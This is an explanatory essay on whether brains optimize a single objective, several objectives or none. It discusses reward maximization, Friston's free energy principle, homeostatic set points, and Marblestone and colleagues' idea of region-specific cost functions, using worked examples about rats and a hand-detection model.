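# Does the brain optimize one objective, many objectives or none?

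## What does it mean to say that a brain optimizes an objective?

Optimization means changing something so that a chosen number becomes as high or as low as circumstances allow. Engineers train an artificial neural network, a program in which many simple units influence one another through adjustable connections, by choosing a number that measures the network's mistakes and adjusting the connections until that number is small. Neuroscientists have borrowed the idea of optimization to explain how brains learn and why animals act as they do, but they disagree about how much it explains. Some think that a single quantity, such as reward, explains nearly everything a brain learns and does. Others think that different parts of the brain improve different quantities, and still others think that animals keep the conditions of their bodies steady and optimize nothing. They disagree partly about the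 facts and partly because people use the word "optimize" for several things that need quite different evidence.

A rat, for example, must eat, drink and keep warm, and meeting one of these needs can make another harder to meet. Producing heat uses up an animal's energy stores and cooling by evaporation uses up its water, whereas moving to a more comfortable spot depletes neither, as *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock* points out. So a rat that shivers through the night will need to eat sooner, and if the food is at the cold end of the cage, it must balance eating against staying warm.

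### The vocabulary

An objective function assigns a number to each state or outcome of a system, and optimizing means raising or lowering that number. When lower is better, the function is called a cost or loss function. For example, a rat might raise an objective such as grams of food per hour, or lower a loss such as the error in its guesses about which spout holds water.

Reward is a number that measures how good the latest outcome was for a learner, such as 1 for a sip of water and 0 for a dry spout. A rat that cared only about the next instant would never cross the cage to drink, so the objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with reward, is a sum of rewards over time. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the usual form, R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …, where R(t) is the reward at step t and the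 discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a sip ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a sip now.

To lower a loss, a learner has to know which way to change each connection. The gradient provides this as a list of slopes, one per connection, each measuring how much the loss would rise if that connection became slightly stronger. Gradient descent changes every connection a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Finding the slopes is hard, because an animal that misses a food pellet cannot tell from the miss which of its millions of synapses (the junctions between neurons) was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes a crude solution, the "twiddle" algorithm, which nudges one connection, checks whether the loss fell, keeps or reverses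 the change, and moves to the next. It works, but very slowly in a large network. Backpropagation, the standard method in artificial networks, computes all the slopes in one pass, working backward layer by layer from the output.

A teaching signal is any signal in the brain that directs how connections change, whether or not it carries information about reward. If a rat reaches for a pellet and its paw lands too far left, a signal of the leftward miss could train the reach without indicating whether the pellet was worth having. Marblestone and colleagues insist on this distinction between teaching signals and reward. They also distinguish the cost functions that train particular circuits from "value functions", which predict the animal's total future reward.

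A set point is the value at which a regulating system tends to hold a variable such as body temperature. Some theories connect set points to reward through a drive, a number that measures how far the body's variables are from their set points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as the reduction of drive, so water is much more rewarding to a thirsty rat than to one that has just drunk its fill.

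### Selection, learning and choice

People apply the word "optimize" to three processes that work at different speeds. Natural selection works over generations. Rats that waste less water leave more young, so their genes become more common. Learning works within one life and changes connections in one brain, as when a rat discovers that the left spout gives water. Choice takes seconds and changes only what the animal does next, such as whether a cold, thirsty rat leaves the nest.

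Learning and weighing options can each happen without the other. A rat might learn a rule such as "when thirsty, turn left" and then follow it without weighing options at the turn. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, propose that much animal and human choice works this way, with the brain learning policies for action directly rather than first working out what each option is worth. Conversely, a rat that compares two familiar routes to the water may make an excellent choice and learn nothing from it.

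The word "optimize" is used most loosely about natural selection. The blog post *What is computational neuroscience?* raises two doubts about the common argument that brains are optimal because they evolved and evolution optimizes. The first is that somebody has to specify what evolution is supposed to be optimizing, and the second is that evolution has a history. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) retells the classic objection, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made in 1979. The decorated spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the curved triangles between its arches, are a by-product of holding up the ceiling with arches, though they look as if the architect planned the building around them. Traits of organisms can also be by-products, or can have originated under pressures unrelated to their present use.

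Even if natural selection has made a trait nearly optimal, we can't infer from this what the brain itself does. Suppose a rat's neurons are placed so that they need the least connecting fibre. Selection could have produced this layout without the rat having a circuit that measures fibre. *Wiring optimization explanation in neuroscience* discusses the view that explaining the layout by how little fibre it needs describes how natural selection shaped it, not a mechanism in the brain.

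Whether the brain optimizes one objective, many or none is a question about learning and choice. Natural selection still matters because it supplies what the learner starts with. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that theories that derive reward from set points leave the set points themselves to be explained by evolution.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

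Marblestone and colleagues concede that many processes can be seen as optimization. Physicists often derive the laws of motion by minimizing a quantity called the action, and evolution can seem to optimize the fitness of replicators. This sense of optimization is so broad that it covers a falling stone. The claim Marblestone and colleagues make about the brain is narrower and could turn out to be false, which is a strength. They hold that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment, which adjust each neuron so that it contributes to a result for the whole network. They also hold that other mechanisms in the brain specify the cost functions, so that evolution can tune these to the needs of the species.

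Someone who announces that the rat's brain optimizes something may mean any of the following:

- The brain computes an objective.
- The brain's connections change so as to improve an objective.
- The rat behaves as if it were improving an objective.
- The brain holds some variable near a value.

**The brain computes an objective.** On this claim, some neural activity represents the quantity being optimized, and the brain uses it. The best-studied candidate is economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. If animals compare all options on one common scale, an abstract representation of value ought to exist somewhere in the nervous system. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes researchers' excitement when they began to find activity that rose and fell with value. Some of these findings are suggestive. For example, *Theory Change in Cognitive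 Neurobiology* cites neurons that respond to an odour that predicts a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

Hayden and Niv argue that correlation with value does not show that a neuron encodes it, because attention, vigour and plans for movement also increase when an animal expects something good, so a neuron that tracks any of them will seem to track value. They use value in the economist's sense, meaning a single quantity that applies to food, water and rest alike and that does not depend on which alternatives are available. To meet that standard in the rat, an experimenter would have to find a signal that matches when the rat likes a food and a drink equally, that stays the same when the other options change, and that shifts the rat's choices when the experimenter alters it. Results on the last point conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced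 accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally linked the values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex to choice. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the finding stated in its title, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of lesions and inactivations as conflicting. The stimulation results make it likely that the region can influence choice, but they do not establish that its neurons use a common scale to do so.

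**Connections change so as to improve an objective.** This can be true even if no neuron represents the objective's value. The standard example is Hebbian plasticity, which adjusts a connection according to how the activity of its two neurons correlates. Marblestone and colleagues note that some forms of it extract the principal components of the input, the directions in which the input varies most, and thereby minimize the error in reconstructing that input. The synapse has access only to local activity, and the loss function appears only in the theorist's analysis. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) distinguishes explicit minimization of a cost from dynamics that a theorist can describe as minimizing a "pseudo cost function".

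Evidence for this claim has to come from the way connections change. Marblestone and colleagues suggest several tests. Researchers could guess the cost function, optimize a simulated network for it, and compare the result with the trained brain. They could also track the strengths of many synapses during learning, which should change mostly in the direction that lowers the cost, with little drift in other directions. In 2016 nobody had done this, because recording enough synapses was too hard. A circuit that is disturbed should return to a low cost, perhaps even to its previous state. Finally, an experimenter who knew which fibres deliver error signals could stimulate them to impose a new cost function and see whether the circuit learned it.

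Comparing end states is the easiest of these tests and also the weakest, because different learning mechanisms can produce the same end state. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, gradient descent in a model network reproduced how a high-level visual area changed after monkeys had trained on objects. But the paper uses gradient descent to work out how the area should change, and allows that the brain may use some other mechanism.

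In *How learning unfolds in the brain*, Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021) examine how neural activity changes during learning. Much of their evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces, in which a monkey moves a cursor on a screen through the activity of about 90 neurons in its motor cortex. The experimenters choose the formula that turns activity into cursor velocity, so they know exactly which changes in activity would improve performance. When they switched to a new formula, the monkeys had to find new activity patterns. Within a day, the monkeys improved more on formulas that fitted the ways their neurons already tended to vary together, and this shared variation hardly changed even where it held performance back. Hennig and colleagues also found several learning processes at work in simple tasks, and large changes in activity unrelated to the task. They keep the optimization framework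 but hold that it must account for such features, partly as constraints on what the brain can change. That is reasonable, but if a theorist may add constraints after seeing the data, almost any learning curve will count as optimization under constraints.

**The rat behaves as if it were improving an objective.** Milton Friedman gave the best-known illustration of this idea in 1953. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered the geometry, though he need not know any. Hayden and Niv point out that economists have mostly been content with "as if", and that neuroeconomists went on to look in the brain for the quantity being optimized. The evidence for the "as if" claim is behaviour alone. An objective function that fits the rat's past choices should also predict choices that were not used to fit it.

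Such claims fail if, for example, a rat reliably prefers food to water, water to warmth and warmth to food, because no fixed scale of value fits those choices. We could let the value of water depend on what the rat did a minute ago, but then every possible sequence of choices would maximize something, and the description would explain nothing. People's choices can also fail to fit a single scale, as in the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins one dollar if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet people will not pay even ten dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But Hayden and Niv report that the value of extra dollars would have to fall so fast to explain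 this game that it would no longer fit what people choose elsewhere.

**The brain holds some variable near a value.** We can test this by disturbing the variable. If we chill a rat's cage and its temperature barely changes while its posture, shivering and position all do, the rat is regulating its temperature. This test doesn't show whether the rat also compares its temperature with a stored target. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes how he used to teach human temperature control as a thermostat, with a set point in the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) and a controller that corrects any departure from it. He then came across a newer account in which separate loops, each with its own sensors and threshold, together control temperature. Narrowing the blood vessels of the skin takes little energy and starts before shivering, which takes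 a lot. In this account, temperature settles where the loops balance, and no part of the system computes an overall body temperature or compares it with a target.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. The thermostat account explains a feverish patient's shivering under a blanket by a raised set point, and the other account explains it by raised thresholds in the separate loops. Circuits give better clues. According to *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, stimulation experiments suggest that a rat uses different circuits to stretch out, groom itself and walk somewhere cooler. This fits the account with separate loops but does not prove it. "Set point" therefore has to mean the value a variable tends towards, whether or not the brain stores that value. Showing mathematically that this kind of regulation can be rewritten as minimizing a loss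 would not reveal which mechanism the animal has.

### One, many or none

The view that the brain has one objective comes in two main versions. The computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that the objective is reward, and that an agent that learned to collect enough of it in a rich world would acquire abilities such as perception and memory in the process. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that it is free energy, an upper limit on how surprising an organism's sensory input is. He thinks brains reduce free energy both by learning and by acting. In both versions, the rat's eating, drinking and nest-building all help to maximize or minimize a single number. *Beyond the reducing valve* keeps the free-energy principle but treats it as one powerful class of objective among others.

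Marblestone, Wayne and Kording argue that the brain optimizes many objectives, which they expect to differ between brain areas and to change as the animal develops. One part of a rat's brain might reduce movement errors while another improves predictions of smell and a third increases reward. Even a single circuit may do too many things for one objective to capture. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* says that reducing everything a circuit must do to one objective function is extremely difficult but well worth attempting.

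William Powers, an engineer turned psychologist, and the neuroscientist Henry Yin are the leading advocates of the view that the brain optimizes no objective. They hold that an animal acts to keep what it senses near internal reference values, and that it is wrong to describe this as maximizing or minimizing. Imeri's loops also have no loss to compute, but they lack a central reference value too, and Imeri makes no claim about the brain as a whole. Hayden and Niv partly agree with Powers and Yin. They doubt that brains routinely compute values in order to choose, but accept that brains learn which actions to take.

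Some of these people are arguing past one another. A theorist who says that everything the rat does maximizes reward may mean only that its behaviour fits that description, while a critic who denies it may mean that no neuron computes the total reward. Both could be right. The positions can also be combined. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built a theory in which an animal learns from reward, defined as meeting the body's needs. They proved that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent in this theory. A brain could also handle different tasks in different ways. The rat might hold its temperature steady through feedback loops that minimize nothing, use reward to learn where the water is, and learn to tell smells apart by predicting what it will smell next.

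## Could a single objective explain everything a brain does?

A theorist who believes in a single objective can accept that a rat stays warm through feedback, finds water through reward and tells smells apart through prediction. On this view, the rat does all three because they serve one end, which is reward in the theory of David Silver and his co-authors and low free energy in Karl Friston's.

### Reward maximization

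Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that animals have the abilities we call intelligent because those abilities help them maximize reward. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward comes from keeping its hunger low. To do that, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them on branches and in snow, choose places to hide them, remember those places and mislead rivals about them. A theorist doesn't need separate objectives for perception, memory and social skill, because a squirrel that lacked any of these would go hungry more often. Similarly, Silver and colleagues think an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat animals that can't.

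Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear even when nobody rewards them directly. This is a stronger claim than saying that an agent will learn a behaviour if it is rewarded for that behaviour, for example by getting a point whenever it names an object correctly. Their best evidence comes from games. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward that stayed at 0 until the end of the game and then became +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned how fights in different parts of the board affect one another. But they concede that their examples are far narrower than the natural world. They offer no guarantee of how fast an agent would learn there, and they call the step from games to general intelligence a conjecture.

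Even if the conjecture is right, we learn little from it about the brain's circuits, because it describes the problem an animal faces and leaves open how the brain solves it. Silver and colleagues allow that an agent might maximize reward by dividing the work into subgoals, such as predicting future reward or learning a model of the world. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. A brain with dozens of teaching signals could therefore fit the theory, as long as they all helped the animal get reward.

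In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) keep the idea of maximizing reward but replace the scalar, a single number, with a vector, a list with separate entries for food, water, pain and so on. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a rat can feed in three places. The first scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for food and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. With weights of one half each, the third place gets 4 and the other two get 5. With unequal weights, one of those two does even better, so no weighted sum selects the third place, which is the compromise.

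This example counts against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general. A rule that gave each place the lower of its two scores would also produce one number, and it would select the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument with strict priorities, such as "choose the safest place, and consider food only to break ties", because no single number can represent that rule if the scores can vary continuously.

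They also argue that an agent with a vector can adapt faster. A rat that remembers only its total reward at each place can't tell how much came from salt and how much from water, so it has to learn again if its need for salt rises. A rat that remembers the two rewards separately can change its route at once. This is a good reason for a brain to learn about different outcomes separately, though the rat could still add the two together when it chooses where to go.

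Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution has a single objective, reproductive success, but argue that it has given animals many others, including food, water, sex and company. Even regulating salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from swallowing and digestion, and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. They think pain and hunger can't share one reward signal, because pain calls for an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. I don't find this last argument convincing, since a single reward could fall steeply with injury and slowly as the stomach empties.

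Many of these goals trigger dopamine release when the animal achieves them unexpectedly, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that this doesn't make dopamine the single reward. They say dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, and one signal can serve many objectives. They make a similar point about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. Its activity may put different goods on a common scale, but food counts for more when the animal is hungry and drink counts for more when it is thirsty. A single objective could still explain this if it depended on the state of the body, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The biological evidence shows that reward has many ingredients, but not that the brain never combines them.

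Part of the disagreement is about AI safety rather than brains. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a powerful machine with a single reward could be dangerous, which is a reason not to build one but isn't evidence about how animal brains work. They also concede that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under natural selection.

A more basic complaint is that "reward" means nothing until somebody specifies what is rewarding. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the claim that reward is enough is so vague that it is almost meaningless. Vamplew and colleagues observe that if we describe a squirrel as maximizing a reward for survival, we still don't know how that reward works or how to write one that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

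Silver and colleagues respond that the choice of reward may matter little. They imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, make tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. This is a reasonable explanation of why animals are clever, but it doesn't explain what they are after. A pebble collector and a squirrel both need eyesight and memory, but the theory has to rely on biology for the fact that the squirrel looks for nuts rather than pebbles.

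### Free energy

Friston starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water and would soon die if it were often on land. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains how the theory expresses this mathematically. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the animal's internal model assigns to o. An observation that is certain has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise here measures improbability, and the animal need not feel surprised.

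To calculate p(o), an animal would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses, which is usually too hard. Friston proposes that it lowers its variational free energy instead:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is a state of the world that the animal can't observe directly, and q(s) is the brain's current guess about it, expressed as probabilities. p(s|o) is the guess the brain should hold after the observation, according to its own model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[q(s)/p(s|o)] weighted by q(s), which measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It equals 0 when the two guesses agree and is positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise.

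Suppose a rat thinks there is a 10% chance that a cat is nearby. According to its model, the chance of hearing rustling is 80% if there is a cat and 20% if there isn't. The overall chance of rustling is then 26%, so when the rat hears some, the surprise is 1.35. The rat should now raise its estimate for the cat to 31%. Until it does, the divergence is 0.12 and the free energy is 1.47. By changing its mind, the rat can bring the free energy down to 1.35 but no further.

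The formula can be rewritten without p(o). As *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets out, free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence between the brain's guess and what it believed before the observation, and accuracy measures how well the guess accounts for the observation. The brain can calculate both terms from its guess and its model, without summing over every possible cause.

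Friston extends this theory of perception to action, and calls reducing free energy through action "active inference". An animal can reduce the divergence by changing its beliefs, and it can act to change what it observes next. The theory has no separate term for what the animal wants. The animal's preferences are the observations to which its model gives a high probability, and "expect" has this technical meaning throughout. An animal can expect a body temperature of 37 degrees while sensing that it is colder.

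We can work through that case with the simplest model in Buckley and colleagues. Let r be the reading from the animal's temperature sensors and m its estimate of its temperature. If the brain's guess is a narrow bell curve, free energy is approximately, apart from constants,

F = (r − m)²/2u + (m − 37)²/2v

where u is the variance that the model assigns to noise in the sensors and v is the variance around the expected 37 degrees. A small v means that the animal holds its expectation firmly. Set both to 1 and let the sensors read 35. If the animal believes the sensors completely, m is 35 and F is 2. If it ignores them, m is 37 and F is again 2. The best estimate is 36, which gives an F of 1. To do better the animal has to change the reading. If it shivers, or moves to a warmer place, until the sensors read 36, its best estimate becomes 36.5 and F falls to 0.25. At 37 degrees F is 0, and the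 animal has made its expectation true.

When the animal always uses its best estimate, the formula simplifies to F = (r − 37)²/2(u + v). This is the squared distance from a set point, divided by a constant, so free energy here plays the same role as a drive in homeostatic theories. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, treat set points in general as prior beliefs about the body. The brain can change such a belief before a problem occurs, for example by raising the set point for blood pressure when the animal may have to fight or flee.

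Buckley and colleagues also simulated an agent that could move along a line with a source of heat on it. The agent began at 20 degrees, but the expected temperature in its model was 4. While it couldn't move, its temperature estimate settled between the two. Once it could move, it travelled until it reached 4 degrees. In the agent's model, the temperature drifted towards 4 by itself. This was false but useful, because the agent had to move to make it come true. Buckley and colleagues had to supply the expected temperature and the information about how movement would change the agent's readings, because minimizing free energy didn't provide either.

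### The dark room

If animals minimize surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation in which Thornton presents it as a dilemma. If an animal's model may contain any expectations at all, the claim that the animal reduces surprise is true by definition. If the model contains none, the theory makes the definite prediction that animals will behave very stupidly.

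Friston replies that an observation is surprising only relative to a model. A dark room offers little variety, but an animal whose model leads it to expect light, food and company will find the room surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models suited to caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some of these expectations may be innate, and gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples.

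*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that this reply is less helpful than it looks. The paper answers the common claim that hunger would drive anyone out of the room with a point from the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable because it gets worse and worse until you die. I think the two sides mean different things by prediction. An animal at 35 degrees might forecast its own temperature perfectly, yet in the worked example its free energy would still be 1, because its model gives a higher probability to 37. The theory can therefore explain why an animal leaves the room, but only if the animal keeps expecting 37 when the evidence is against it.

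Sun and Firestone make this point. A thirsty animal that expects to drink can remove the mismatch by drinking or by ceasing to expect to drink, which may be easier. People go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, and without food during religious fasts and hunger strikes, which counts against the reply that the animal can't revise the expectation. If the theorist writes each exception into the expectation, the expectation becomes an after-the-fact description of what people do.

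Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* that expectations differ in precision, the inverse of variance. Some expectations about the body are very precise from birth, and others become precise through habit or learning from parents and peers. Their ranking isn't fixed, so a hunger striker's commitment can outweigh the expectation of eating. In the temperature example, raising v from 1 to 100 cuts the free energy at 35 degrees from 1 to 0.02, so the animal has almost no reason to shiver. This answers the objection about hunger strikes but raises the question of what sets the precisions.

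Curiosity offers another answer to the dark room problem. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent can minimize expected free energy, which concerns the observations its actions are likely to bring. Such an agent will explore, because finding things out reduces its errors in the long run. This may well explain why a rat investigates a new cage, but Sun and Firestone doubt that it explains why people dance, give to charity or ride rollercoasters.

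### Can the principle fit any behaviour?

Sun and Firestone compare Friston's reply with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's defence of his claim that reinforcement explains behaviour. When critics mentioned people who talk to themselves or play music alone, Skinner said that these people reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that this answer is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction has the same problem. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay, we could equally say that they dance because they predict that they won't sit still.

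Friston accepts that his principle contains a tautology. He compares it with natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist, and says the principle characterizes living systems. Clark likes the unity the principle brings but worries that it accommodates too many ways of life and kinds of mind. He thinks it is an open empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains directly and how much depends on accidents of evolution and upbringing.

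The comparison with natural selection is fair, but it isn't enough to defend Friston's claim. Biologists explain particular traits by measuring how they affect survival and reproduction in a particular environment. Someone who explains a rat's behaviour by free energy likewise has to specify the rat's model before seeing what the rat does. The temperature example could be tested this way. The variances u and v determine both how warm a chilled animal judges itself to be and how strongly minimizing free energy drives it to warm up. An experimenter could estimate the variances from the animal's judgements, then use them to predict how hard it will work to get warm. The model also predicts that a chilled animal will judge itself warmer than its sensors indicate, which an ordinary thermostat model does not. If these predictions failed, that would be evidence against this model, but a defender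 of the general principle could propose another one.

Haken and Portugali (2021), in *Information and Self-Organization II*, argue that Friston's free-energy principle is incomplete because it describes how systems keep a steady state but not how they switch abruptly to a new one, as when someone staring at an ambiguous picture starts to see a different figure. Friston could answer that an animal in a changing world needs a model that itself moves between states. If he can always add such moves to the model, that closes the supposed gap, but abrupt switches can then no longer be used to test the principle.

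### One form, many contents

Both theories specify whether an animal maximizes or minimizes a quantity, but neither specifies most of what determines that quantity. In simple cases, one theory can be translated into the other. For any reward R(o), we can give the animal a model in which the probability of each observation o is proportional to e raised to the power R(o). The surprise of an observation is then −R(o) plus a constant, so an animal that minimizes surprise also maximizes reward. If water is worth 1 and a dry spout 0, the model assigns water about 2.7 times the probability of a dry spout.

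Silver and colleagues object that minimizing free energy can't direct an agent towards a wide range of goals, such as checkmating an opponent. But a theorist can give the agent a model that assigns a high probability to winning at chess, and Silver and colleagues themselves mention that researchers can approximate reward maximization in a probabilistic framework. The more interesting difference is that expected free energy favours actions that reduce uncertainty as well as actions that bring preferred observations. Simply translating reward into surprise doesn't capture the preference for reducing uncertainty.

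That extra term also makes it less clear that the free energy theory has one objective. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes agents as optimizing two complementary functions, with variational free energy guiding perception and expected free energy guiding action. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent with no preferences reaches its lowest free energy by having accurate beliefs, but once the theorist gives it preferences, it does so by getting what it prefers. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) says that variational free energy is just a mathematical construct and that its biological content has to come from somewhere else.

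Supporters also disagree about how much the theory should cover. *The Problems with Prediction* reports that some use prediction to explain how living things organize themselves, while others limit it to the brain or even to part of cognition. On the narrowest view, the theory does not offer a single objective for the whole brain.

A theory of one objective could still be a substantial claim. Someone would have to write down one function for a particular animal, including how the value of food or warmth changes with the state of its body, and then show that everything the animal learns serves that function. The claim would fail if, for example, two circuits kept learning in ways that undermined each other even as the overall value of the function fell. But if a theorist may choose a new function for every species, brain region and hour of the day, "one objective" means only that the same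 kind of equation applies everywhere, and someone who believes in many objectives can agree with that. As they stand, reward maximization and the free energy principle are closer to ways of stating an animal's objective than to discoveries of what that objective is.

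## Why might brain regions have different objectives that change with age?

Reward maximization and the free energy principle don't specify what a squirrel or a rat seeks, which depends on its biology. Marblestone and colleagues think evolution gave different parts of the brain different cost functions that change as the animal grows up.

"Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience" (2016) proposed that the brain optimizes cost functions, that these functions differ between regions and change with age, and that the optimization happens in circuits whose layout already suits the problem. Some brain areas, for example, have dense loops of connections that look suited to holding information briefly, while the thalamus, near the centre of the brain, seems to route signals between other areas. An area could calculate its own cost, for instance by checking how well it models its input,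 or another area could supply it.

Marblestone and colleagues start from how little instruction an animal gets. Nobody tells a young rat which smells come from food and which from cats, and a mistake about cats can kill it. But it receives an enormous amount of unlabelled sight, sound and smell. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in such input without being given the right answers, for example by predicting what will come next. They see no reason why a generic algorithm of this kind, however powerful, would learn what an animal needs in the order it needs it. A network that only predicted images might devote much of its capacity to leaves moving in the wind. They therefore argue that evolution had to find a sequence of cost functions, each of which prepares the brain for the next.

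Marblestone and colleagues give faces as an example. A brain area might begin by detecting anything with two dots above a line, which is a poor definition of a face but picks out many real ones. Once the area represents faces, error signals from areas that deal with social reward could train it to distinguish expressions. They call this process bootstrapping. The early cost function doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it gets the later one started.

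This argument is about the speed and order of learning. It shows that a baby may not have time to learn about faces by general learning alone, though a general learner might still succeed with enough experience. It also leaves open whether the local cost functions all serve one overall objective. *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated animal that makes two choices in a row. Each choice leads to one of two places with some probability, and the animal may find a reward at the end. One part of its brain learns directly from rewards which actions lead to them. Another part maps where each action leads, but can store only a few of these transitions.

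Farrell and Toyoizumi compared two ways of using that limited memory. The animal could store the steps that had led to reward, or the steps nearest the starting point, which would help it reach any location. After 200 runs they moved the reward. In one version, with room for four steps, storing the rewarded steps worked better until the reward moved. Then the animal that had mapped the area near the start did better for about 25 runs before falling behind. If rewards move often enough, the animal benefits when the mapping part ignores the current reward. Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, specializes in this kind of general knowledge while deeper structures learn from reward. They haven't tested this in animals, and in the model both parts still help the animal collect reward.

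### From moving objects to hands and gaze

The most detailed demonstration of bootstrapping comes from a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) describe in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*. It models how infants learn to recognize hands and to tell where other people are looking. Both are hard to learn from images alone, because hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out, and the cues to where someone is looking can be subtle. The model learned both from about 65 minutes of video, without labels for hands or gaze direction.

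The program started with a simple motion cue that Ullman and colleagues call a "mover" event, in which a moving thing reaches a stationary one and makes it move or change. To detect these events, the program divided each frame into small squares. It looked for a square that stayed still for at least two seconds, had motion enter and leave it within a second, and then stayed still again but looked different. If someone picks up a cup, for example, the square where the cup stood meets this description, so the program can detect the event without recognizing cups or hands. Infants are sensitive to one object launching another, though Ullman and colleagues leave open whether this sensitivity is innate or acquired early.

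Next, the program cut out the patch of image around each event and followed it for two seconds. About 65% of the patches showed hands. The program used 2,500 patches to train a standard image classifier, with another 2,500 from nearby as examples of things that weren't hands. The resulting detector was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, because most of the hands in its training patches were grasping.

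The program then used its own most confident detections as new training examples. It tracked each detected hand as it moved away from the object and changed shape. It also learned where hands tend to be in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then use a familiar arm position to find a hand in a new shape, or a familiar hand shape to learn a new arm position. After three rounds, the detector was almost as good as one trained on hands that people had labelled in the same videos.

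Finally, the model learned to estimate the direction of a person's gaze from their face. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at each mover event the model stored an image of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and took a weighted average of their directions. Ullman and colleagues trained it on seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each of the eight. It was nearly as accurate as two adults who judged the same pictures. The researchers excluded 80 of the 887 pictures because the model's face detector failed or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees.

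The learner became more accurate than its training signal. A third of the patches from mover events weren't hands, yet the first detector made errors only 3% of the time. The wrong patches had little in common, since one might show a rolling ball and another the edge of a table, but the hands resembled one another, so the classifier learned what hands look like. The later gains came from tracking and body position, which can reveal hands that mover events miss, such as one waving in the air. If the errors had all been of one kind, the learner would have copied them. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who saw a mechanical device move objects often enough would come to treat it somewhat like a hand.

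The choice of teaching signal strongly affected how well the program found hands. When it selected patches with any strong motion, only 17% contained hands. When it selected eye-catching regions, or regions likely to contain an object of any kind, fewer than 1% did. Even a detector trained on views of a person's own hands was right only about 15% of the time, compared with 97% for the one trained on mover events. But the general-purpose methods in this comparison date from 2010 or earlier, so their failure shows only that a specific cue greatly helped the learners of that time. A modern general-purpose network might still discover hands without one.

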